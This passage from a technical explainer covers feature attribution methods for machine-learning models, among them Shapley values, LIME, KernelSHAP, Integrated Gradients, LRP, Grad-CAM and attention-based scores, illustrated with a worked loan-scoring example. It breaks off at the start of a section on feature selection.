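Additivity is the most disputed of the four. It suits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, but it is harder to justify for a model that is not a sum. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* quotes a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. But the remaining properties are not enough by themselves. The paper describes a rule that satisfies them but violates additivity by giving every non-null feature an equal share. This rule would assign 30 points each to income and the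 record. In a linear model, it would give the same score to a feature that moved the prediction by 1 and one that moved it by 1,000.

Lundberg and Lee exclude them in another way. They require consistency, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every set rises or stays the same, its score must not fall. This requirement is easier to defend for explanations, since a score that fell while the feature mattered more would mislead anyone comparing two models. They derive the Shapley value from consistency and completeness, but the derivation also needs symmetry, which they treat as redundant. The rule that always adds income first is complete and consistent too, yet it gives 20 and 40.

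### LIME: fitting a line to nearby inputs

LIME does not start from axioms. It asks which simple model best imitates the complex one around the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. **Perturb the input.** LIME turns each feature into a switch. When the switch is on, the feature keeps its actual value, and when it is off, the feature is missing. For a text, a switch removes a word. For an image, it greys out a patch of similar pixels. LIME sets the switches at random many times and records the model's output for each setting.
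2. **Weight by nearness.** Each perturbed input gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the neighbourhood narrow.
3. **Fit a sparse linear model.** LIME picks at most K features using the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.
4. **Read off the coefficients.** These are the attribution scores.

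We can work this out exactly for the loan applicant. Let D² be the number of features switched off, and suppose that all eight combinations occur equally often and that LIME may keep all three features. The coefficients are then

income: 20 + 30p, clean record: 10 + 30p, phone: 0

where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). This p is the weighted share of the samples in which any given feature is switched on. A narrow neighbourhood consists mostly of applicants who still have the other feature, so each score includes more of the interaction:

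| Kernel width σ | Steady income | Clean record | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 31.9 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 26.9 | 63.7 |
| Very large | 35 | 25 | 60 |

LIME gives the same result as leave-one-out with the narrowest neighbourhood. With the widest, it matches the Shapley value here only because the model has no interaction among three or more features. The widest neighbourhood weights all sets of features equally, which in general produces the Banzhaf value. This is the average of a feature's contributions over all sets rather than all orders. If the lender added a bonus for having all three features, each feature would get a third of it under the Shapley value but only a quarter under the Banzhaf value, which would leave the last quarter unassigned.

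The width can change the sign of a score. Suppose a steady income by itself took away 20 points instead of adding 20, with the rest of the formula unchanged. Its coefficient would be −20 + 30p, which is −5 in a very wide neighbourhood and +10 in a very narrow one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that such reversals can occur in LIME's version for tables of data, and its experiments find them among coefficients large enough for a user to see. In that version, very narrow neighbourhoods also shrink all the coefficients to zero, so the paper recommends wide ones. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that some widths can make LIME leave out a feature that matters to the prediction.

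*OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a wider kernel makes explanations more stable from one run to the next but makes the line fit the model less closely near the input. *BayLIME* (2020) states that there is no effective way to find the best width. "Local" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses σ, which is one reason attribution methods disagree in practice.

Sparsity also removes information. With K = 1 and a wide neighbourhood, the applicant's explanation would give steady income 35 points and omit her payment record. Ribeiro and colleagues limit K because people can't take in hundreds of weights, and they suggest reporting how well the fitted line matches the model. In the loan example, the wide fit with all the features accounts for 89% of the variation among the eight combinations. The rest comes from the interaction, which no line can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues also note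 that the switches can be unsuitable. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, greying out patches will not reveal that it depends on the tone.

### From LIME to KernelSHAP

The same regression yields Shapley values if the weights are right. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gives a set of size s the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fitted line to match the model exactly at both. With this constraint, the scores must add up to the total. There is no penalty for using many features, so KernelSHAP drops LIME's sparsity.

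For three features, the six sets between the empty set and the full one all have the weight 1/3. The best-fitting linear model that starts at 10 and ends at 70 has the coefficients 35, 25 and 0. With more features, the weights differ greatly. Among 15 features, a set of one or of 14 has 1,716 times the weight of a set of seven. LIME gives more weight to sets closer to the original input, whereas KernelSHAP gives equal weight to sets close to the full input and sets close to the empty one. Sets at both extremes show most clearly the effect of adding a single feature first or last.

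The result predates machine learning researchers' interest in it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) credits the proof to a 1988 paper by Charnes and others, and Lundberg and Lee mention finding a parallel in econometrics while preparing their manuscript.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional removal, but KernelSHAP fills in missing values as though the features were independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* points out that KernelSHAP therefore computes the interventional version. The term "SHAP values" alone can refer to either version.

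### The cost of every subset

An exact Shapley value requires v for all 2^d subsets of the features, which is eight values for the loan model, about a million for 20 features, and roughly 10³⁰ for a text of 100 words. Since each value takes at least one run of the model, exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as features are added, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

The simplest remedy is to sample orders instead of listing them all. One random order gives steady income either 20 or 50 points, a typical error of 15. Averaging 100 independent orders reduces the error to about 1.5 points, and halving that takes four times as many orders. M orders take about M × d evaluations. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses 50 orders to score the passages that a language model receives along with a question. For ten passages, this takes about 500 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for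 the exact answer. For 50 passages, it would take about 2,500, compared with about 10¹⁵.

A common improvement pairs each sampled set with its complement, the set of all the other features. For orders, this means also running each one backwards. The order A, B, C gives income 20 and C, B, A gives it 50, so their average is the exact answer, 35. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that pairing works so well because the Shapley value depends only on the difference between a set's value and its complement's. Pairing measures that difference directly, and the irrelevant part of the value function cancels out.

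Other methods fit a model to the sampled values. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit boosted trees, calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly, and use sampling only to estimate the correction for the trees' errors. Their error is up to 11 times lower than that of sampling orders and up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. OddSHAP (Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) had the best average rank among 11 estimators on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature. On a health survey with 79 features, which form about 6 × 10²³ subsets, it used 5,864 evaluations and had a mean squared error about 60 times lower than that of sampling orders.

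Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for random forests and boosted trees without sampling. Each leaf's output depends only on the few features tested on the way to it, so a short formula gives the Shapley values for that leaf. Shapley values are additive, so the method sums them over the leaves and then over the trees. The amount of computation grows with the size of the trees instead of the number of feature subsets.

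When a tree splits on a missing feature, one version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. This matches conditional removal only in some cases. In the earlier population, half the applicants have a steady income, and 80% of those have a clean record, compared with 20% of the rest. If a tree tests income first and then the payment record, and we know only that income is steady, TreeSHAP returns 62, the correct conditional value. If we know only that the record is clean, it weights the two income branches equally and returns 45, which is the interventional value, while the conditional value is 60. If the tree tested the features in the other order, its predictions would be the same but TreeSHAP would explain them differently.

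The amount of computation remains a serious obstacle for large neural networks. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, where a single input can contain thousands of tokens. It reports that an accurate KernelSHAP estimate can need thousands of model runs per input, which it calls impractical for these models.

### Whether a fair share is an explanation

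Shapley designed his rule to fairly settle the competing claims of players who cooperate and then have to divide what they have earned. Features have no claims to a prediction, so it is not obvious why dividing the prediction fairly among them should explain it.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* develops this objection by pointing out that people who want an explanation often ask why one thing happened instead of another. Each change that the Shapley formula averages answers a question of this kind. For steady income, these changes are 20 and 50 points. Their average, 35, is not the effect of a steady income on any applicant.

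People also want to know what to do. The paper gives the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's score is +2. Since her x is above average and its score is positive, she might try to raise it further, but any change to x would lower the output, which is already at its maximum.

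The equal split can also hide how different the features are. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the expected output is zero until every feature is known, so all the features get the same score. For the input (1, 10), the product is 10 and each feature gets 5, although one value is ten times the other.

The paper's last example is a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. This beetle has both. The paper argues that people prefer to cite the temperature because the wings depend on it and would still have grown if one of the mutations had been missing. It regards this preference as fundamentally at odds with dividing credit. The Shapley values, however, are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, which matches people's choice of main cause but also gives the mutations some credit.

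One reply is that the feature scores together explain why this applicant scored 70 rather than 10. The paper accepts this reading but objects that the usual baseline, an average prediction, may not correspond to any possible case. That is a reason to use a real comparison case, as in the loan example, though doing so doesn't explain what the individual score of 35 means.

Covert and colleagues defend removing features on psychological grounds. People commonly explain an event by imagining that one factor had been absent, and removing features from a model does the same thing. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one factor. This argument supports removal in general, but it is weaker support for the Shapley value, because Mill's comparison changes one factor and holds the others fixed, as leave-one-out does.

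Lundberg and Lee also report user studies in which SHAP values matched people's intuitions better than several other methods did. These studies are evidence that people find this way of dividing the output reasonable, but they don't show whether it helps people predict or change what the model does.

Another reply is to drop the symmetry axiom when causal knowledge is available. Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed in 2019, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If a steady income makes a clean record possible, income always comes first, and the scores become 20 and 40. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* objects that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows. Critics also disagree about which axiom is at fault. Taimeskhanov and Garreau reject completeness but keep additivity, which that paper questions.

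Another criticism of Shapley values comes from logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. The paper proves that irrelevant features can get non-zero scores and relevant ones can get zero. For example, a lender might approve anyone with a steady income or a guarantor, where half of all applicants have a steady income and half, independently, have a guarantor. If an applicant has a steady income but no guarantor, her income guarantees approval. The missing guarantor is therefore irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −0.125. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests the fault lies in counting every set of features, when some sets should have no part in an explanation.

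The negative score is calculated correctly. If we did not know her income, learning that she had no guarantor would lower her chance of approval from 75% to 50%, and the Shapley value includes that drop. Whether that drop should count depends on what "important" means. Shapley values are unsuitable for a user who wants to know which facts were enough for the decision.

### Scores for combinations

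Much of the trouble comes from forcing an interaction into scores for single features. An interaction score reports it separately. For two features i and j, added to a set S that contains neither, the interaction is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between income and the payment record is 70 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 30, with or without the phone. When the result varies with S, the Shapley interaction index averages it over the possible sets. If an explanation lists the pair's 30 points separately, also dividing them between the single features would count them twice. The loan explanation becomes 20 points for income, 10 for the record and 30 for having both, which describes the formula completely.

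Interaction scores can also separate models that single scores confuse. Here two features go from 0 to 1 under three rules:

| The output is 1 if | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| both features are 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |
| at least one is 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| exactly one is 1 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

The first two rules have identical Shapley values. The interaction is positive when both features are needed and negative when one makes the other redundant. Under the third rule, both Shapley values are zero even though changing either feature always changes the output.

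Language provides many such cases. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which could suggest that the model treats "fails" as praise. An interaction score shows that the praise comes from the two words together.

Combinations are difficult to measure because there are so many. A 500-word text has 124,750 pairs of words and more than 20 million triples. Earlier methods that examined every combination could handle only about 20 features. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It hides words in patterns based on an error-correcting code, which is used to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each important combination leaves a recognisable trace in the model's outputs, so SPEX can find it without testing them all.

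SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that important combinations tend to contain smaller important ones. In two tasks, when one feature was dropped from a top combination, the remaining combination was also in the top group more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from what was hidden, and extracts the largest interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

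Tests of the method used film reviews and reading-comprehension passages of 256 to 512 words, among other inputs. Its explanations predicted the model's output under random masking about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear fit to single features. But explaining a 256-word review took between 4,096 and 16,384 runs of the model.

Butler and colleagues also mention that SHAP did worse on this measure than always guessing the average output. The measure scores the fit to random masks, while Shapley values have to satisfy other constraints, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. In the loan example, adding up the applicant's Shapley values accounts for 78% of the variation among the combinations, compared with 89% for the best-fitting line. Both fall short of 100% because of the interaction.

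ProxySPEX reports the interactions in the boosted trees, which may also differ from the model they imitate. ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, can correct for the difference by sampling. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and works with more than 1,000 features. But the correction becomes noisy as the number of features or the size of the combinations grows, so Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. On long texts, users will usually have to rely on the trees alone.

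It is also unclear how well people can use these explanations. On one dataset, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's interactions agreed with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer each question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators produced a flat list rather than logical combinations like SPEX's, so the agreement doesn't show that people understand the combinations. A list of 200 interactions is also much harder to read than a handful of highlighted words, even though it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions.

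## Scores computed from gradients and backward passes

ProxySPEX and similar methods run a model thousands of times to explain one text. For neural networks, backpropagation can produce scores with less computation. Developers use this procedure to train networks. It works back from the output through the layers, computing the derivative of the output with respect to every number along the way. If it continues to the input, it gives one derivative per feature, so one forward and one backward pass can score every pixel of a photograph of any size.

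### The gradient and gradient times input

The simplest score for feature i is its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly:

∂f/∂xᵢ

The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show the size of the gradient at each pixel. For a colour image, the value at each pixel is the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels, so the map shows where a small change would matter but not whether that change would raise or lower the class score.

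Because a gradient is a rate, it depends on the units. If a lender records income in thousands of euros instead of euros, the gradient for income becomes 1,000 times larger, although every applicant gets the same decision as before. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value removes this dependence:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each feature by that feature's value. In a linear model, this score is the feature's weight times its value, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature goes from a baseline of zero to its actual value.

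To apply gradient times input to the loan formula, 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB, we have to treat A and B as continuous variables. For the applicant with all three features, the gradient is 20 + 30B = 50 for steady income and 10 + 30A = 40 for the clean record. Both inputs are 1, so the scores are also 50 and 40. These are the same scores leave-one-out gave, and they also count the interaction twice because each includes the full 30 from the AB term.

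Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, when a model is nearly linear, many of the more complex methods give scores close to gradient times input. Their result covers any method that satisfies completeness, gives unused features a score of zero, and adds up scores when models are added together. The scores from such a method equal a gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The model's curvature limits the size of that remainder, provided that small changes in the model's outputs cause only limited changes in the scores. They suggest that these methods may also share the faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to trace the edges in a picture. A map that mainly traces edges may look convincing whatever the model has learned, and some image methods produce similar maps even after researchers randomise the model's parameters.

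### Saturation

A gradient describes only what happens close to the input, which can be misleading if the output has stopped changing there. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1. When x is greater than 1, 1 − x is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and the function's output stays at 1.

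At x = 2 the output has flattened, which is called saturation, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. But moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have caused the change.

It also happens in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gradually brightened photographs from black to normal brightness and recorded the output of Inception V4, an image classifier. The score for the correct class rose quickly while the picture was still dark and then barely changed. Near normal brightness, the gradient may therefore be small even for pixels that the classifier depends on.

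### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. If b is the baseline, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the first factor is the distance the feature moves. In the saturated network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

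The scores always add up in this way. To prove it, write the output along the line as a function of α alone:

g(α) = f(b + α(x − b))

By the chain rule, its derivative is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and this equals f(x) − f(b). The right side becomes the sum of the scores IGᵢ. The scores therefore sum to f(x) − f(b), which is the completeness property.

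The proof requires a continuous function that has a gradient almost everywhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Decision trees don't, because their output changes in jumps. The output is flat between the jumps, so Integrated Gradients would give every feature a score of zero.

Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Completeness provides a check, because if the scores don't add up to the correct value, the user needs more points. Any baseline passes this check with enough points, so it can't detect a badly chosen baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of each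 score.

The method has exposed faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a certain biological target, and found that several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. The method also revealed that a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need counted the name "Charles" as evidence for a yes/no question.

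### Why the loan scores match the Shapley values

For the loan applicant, all three features rise together along the straight line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), so A = B = C = α. The gradient for income along this line is 20 + 30α, which averages 35. The gradient for the clean record is 10 + 30α, which averages 25. The gradient for the phone is always 0.

These are also the applicant's Shapley values, although Integrated Gradients increases all the features together in small steps instead of adding whole features in different orders. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes Integrated Gradients as the counterpart of the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use for sharing costs. The results match here because the interaction in the loan formula is a product, 30AB, and both procedures divide a product equally among its factors. They also match for any formula made up of such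 products, as long as no feature appears squared or in some other curved form.

If the interaction is written as 30A²B instead, nobody's score changes, because A is always 0 or 1 for a real applicant and so A² equals A. The Shapley values also stay at 35 and 25, because they depend only on the scores of possible applicants. But the gradient for income along the line is now 20 + 60α², which averages 40, and the gradient for the record is 10 + 30α², which averages 20. Integrated Gradients now gives income five more points and the record five fewer, only because the two formulas differ at fractional values of A, such as half a steady income. The Shapley value is therefore the safer choice for yes/no features like these.

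The two methods can also give different scores when features are continuous. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,3). The first number is smaller along the whole straight line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 1 and the second number 0. Each number's Shapley value is 0.5, because setting either one back to 0 reduces the output to 0. They regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective. Integrated Gradients credits the number that limited the output along one particular path, while the Shapley value splits the credit because both numbers had to rise.

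For large inputs, the choice of method often depends on how much computation it takes. Going through the pixels of a 100 by 100 image one at a time, in even a single random order, takes about 10,000 runs of the network.

### The baseline and the path

As with any fixed baseline, a feature that already has its baseline value scores 0, here because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is 0. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a photograph that Inception V4 correctly classified as a killer whale, but whose explanation did not highlight the black parts of the whale.

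The article notes that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, since a method should not highlight absent features. But black pixels can be empty background in one part of a picture and part of a whale in another. Similarly, zero might seem a neutral baseline for blood sugar in a medical model, but a patient with that level would be dying, and the explanation would still give the measurement no importance.

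Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero. They say a near-zero output is not enough by itself. Someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" was exactly zero, but an explanation that used this picture as a baseline could include artefacts of the alteration. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. No actual word has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

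*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives for images, each with its own drawback:

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| A single colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| The valid image farthest from the original | It contains a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy | It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the original by chance |

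Averaging the scores over many random baselines largely removes the last problem. The expected gradients method does this efficiently by drawing a new baseline and a new point on the line for each gradient. If the baselines are real cases from the dataset, the comparison resembles the one made by interventional removal. But the user still has to choose which set of baselines to draw from.

The path from the baseline to the input is a separate choice, and different paths can give different scores. The completeness proof works for any smooth path. In the loan model, raising income first and then the payment record gives them scores of 20 and 40, the same as that order gives in the Shapley calculation. A straight path has the advantage of giving equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

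The straight-line path can also put much of the weight on unusual inputs. In the experiment with gradually brightened photographs, most of the total score accumulated while the images were very dark, so the explanation mainly reflected the network's response to images that were probably rare in its training data. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) uses a path that adapts to the model to reduce the noise in such explanations. Other methods gradually sharpen a blurred image instead of brightening a black one.

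### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through a network, but it passes back a quantity called relevance instead of a derivative. All the relevance starts at the output. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. A common version of the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

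Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i (the number it passes on), wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. The small number ε prevents division by a value close to zero.

For example, suppose that a network's output is 3h₁ + h₂, where

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(4x₂)

If x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5, both hidden units equal 2 and the output is 8. With a negligible ε, the rule passes 6 units of relevance to h₁ and 2 to h₂. Three quarters of h₁'s input came from x₁, so h₁ passes 4.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂. All of h₂'s relevance goes to x₂. The scores are therefore 4.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, which add up to the output of 8. LRP is designed to preserve this total at every layer, a property called conservation.

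In this network, gradient times input also gives 4.5 and 3.5. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree for any ReLU network that adds no constants between its layers. The basic rule therefore does not solve saturation. For example, in the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none reaches x.

DeepLIFT handles that case by comparing each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input. For each nonlinear unit, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. With a baseline of x = 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so x gets 0.5 for each unit of its change, or 1 in total.

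DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients because it does not compute an integral. But ratios over large steps do not combine across layers as derivatives do. As a result, Sundararajan and colleagues could construct two networks that have equal outputs on all inputs but different DeepLIFT and LRP scores, which violates implementation invariance. Dividing the change from the baseline into many small steps reduces the problem, and in the limit one version of DeepLIFT becomes Integrated Gradients.

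### Grad-CAM: a map from a late layer

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It is designed for convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps: grids of numbers that show how strongly some learned pattern is present in each part of the image. The method takes the maps of a late layer and proceeds in three steps. It first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, and averages these gradients over each map to give the map a weight. It then adds up the maps using those weights:

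L = ReLU(Σₖ weightₖ × mapₖ)

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Suppose one map responds to dogs' ears and has a weight of 2 for the class "dog", while another responds to grass and has a weight of −1. A cell where the first map has the value 3 and the second has the value 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If a cell's score is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, so the final picture leaves out evidence against the class.

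Grad-CAM's map is coarse. If the layer has 14 by 14 cells and the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. When a picture contains several similar objects, Grad-CAM often highlights only one of them. Its scores don't add up to the output, so they show where the evidence is but not how much each region contributed.

These methods need gradients or activations, which someone who can query a lender's model but not inspect it does not have. LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs. Although the methods in this section use the model's internals, they still report one score for each input feature or region. In the LRP example, the explanation would be 4.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, with no mention of h₁ and h₂.

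### Backward passes through transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and update the vectors layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head scores every token it can draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and takes a weighted sum of information from those tokens.

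The softmax step can also cause saturation. When several influential tokens carry the same information, lowering the attention score of one shifts weight to the others, and the output hardly changes. The gradients for these scores are therefore small, even though the tokens influence the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses this by changing the softmax during the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together.

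*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes another modified backward pass, called LTP. It starts from the vector the model uses to compute the logit of the target token and passes this vector back through a simplified, linear version of each layer. A token's score is the product of its embedding and the vector that arrives at its position. LTP resembles gradient times input but uses different rules for the attention heads and other nonlinear parts.

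They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should sharply lower the probability of the correct next token, and keeping only the top tokens should preserve it. The table shows the second result minus the first, so higher is better:

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Sentiment of film reviews |
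|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient was no better than a random ranking on two of the three tasks. LTP came first on all three, although its lead over attention weights was small for questions about a passage, where the answer usually depends on a few words. Its largest advantage was on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that the test's inputs with zeroed embeddings may be unlike anything the model was trained on. They also warn that LTP's linear approximation may be less accurate where parts of the model interact strongly.

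Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that earlier versions of LRP for transformers left out the relevance belonging to each token's position, which a transformer receives along with the token's identity. They added rules to include it in the scores. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3 8B, this raised one measure of the ranking's quality from 0.365 to 0.377. Using the positional relevance alone gave 0.374. In image models, the new version was better at identifying unimportant regions, but in half the comparisons it was slightly worse at identifying the most important ones.

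### The dispute over attention weights

A 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace found that attention weights do not always agree with gradient-based scores or with the model's actual behaviour. Bakish and colleagues identify this paper as the source of the main objection to using attention weights as attributions. The weights are appealing for this purpose because the model already computes them and they seem to show which tokens it used.

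One reason is that a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the size of the information it carries. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose information has a size of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose information has a size of 5. The first token contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5. Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a token is evidence for or against an answer. After a few layers, the vector at one token's position contains information from many other tokens, so a high weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the original word mattered.

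Attention rollout tries to solve the last problem by combining the weights across layers. In the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, it scored 2.5, 28.9 and 7.1 on the three tasks, worse than the plain average on each. The plain average also beat Integrated Gradients on all three, so attention can be a useful guide to which tokens matter, at least in these tasks, even though the weights do not measure how much each token contributed.

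Indirect influence is especially important when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a picture in which an officer's cap supports the answer. When they measured only direct influence on the answer, the cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest route through the written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd. The cap rose because it had influenced intermediate words such as "wearing" and "badge".

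They also found that existing methods tend to rank text above images when they score both together. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of these methods ranked option letters and punctuation among the ten most important tokens, but no part of the image. To correct this, the paper's own method, VTRACE, masks the image, the text, and then both, and measures how much the log-probability of the response drops. It then uses Shapley values to divide that drop between image and text. It uses the model's internal signals only to rank tokens within the image and within the text. On the MMStar benchmark with Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the tokens that VTRACE ranked highest reduced the likelihood of the original response faster than removing those chosen by any of the seven other methods.

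## How feature attribution relates to feature selection

Removing the highest-scoring tokens in the VTRACE test meant choosing a subset of features, which is called feature selection. Analysts have long used feature selection to decide which variables a model should receive, and newer methods use it to explain single predictions. Many practitioners select features by their attribution scores, but Zheng and Raskutti (2026) warn in *MinShap* that attribution measures how much a feature contributes, whereas selection requires determining whether the feature is redundant once the others are available.

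### Selecting features to build a model

Methods that select features for a new model usually fall into three groups. Filter methods compare each feature with the target, the outcome the model should predict, before training begins. For example, a filter might keep the 20 variables that correlate most strongly with house prices. This is fast, but it misses features that matter only in combination, such as two coin tosses when the output depends only on whether they differ.

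Wrapper methods train the model on different subsets of features and keep the subset that predicts best on held-out data. They can find features that work well in combination, but trying every subset soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so most wrappers add or remove one feature at a time.

Embedded methods select features during training. The Lasso, for example, selects the features that keep non-zero coefficients. LIME uses it to shorten its explanations. In simulations by Zheng and Raskutti, the Lasso was the fastest method but worked reasonably well only when the outcome came from a mostly linear formula.

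All these selection methods use the true outcomes and change the final model, whereas attribution takes the model as it is. In the earlier house-price example, a good selection method would have removed the coin toss before training, but a good attribution method reports its effect.

### Selecting features to explain a prediction

Feature selection can also explain an existing model, by giving a subset of the input's features, such as "the steady income and the clean payment record". Covert and colleagues describe several definitions of the best subset, and these can give different subsets even for the loan applicant. Her score, as before, is 10 with nothing known, 30 with only her income, 20 with only her payment record and 70 with both.

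| Task | Features selected |
|---|---|
| Keep the one feature that gives the highest score | Income (30) |
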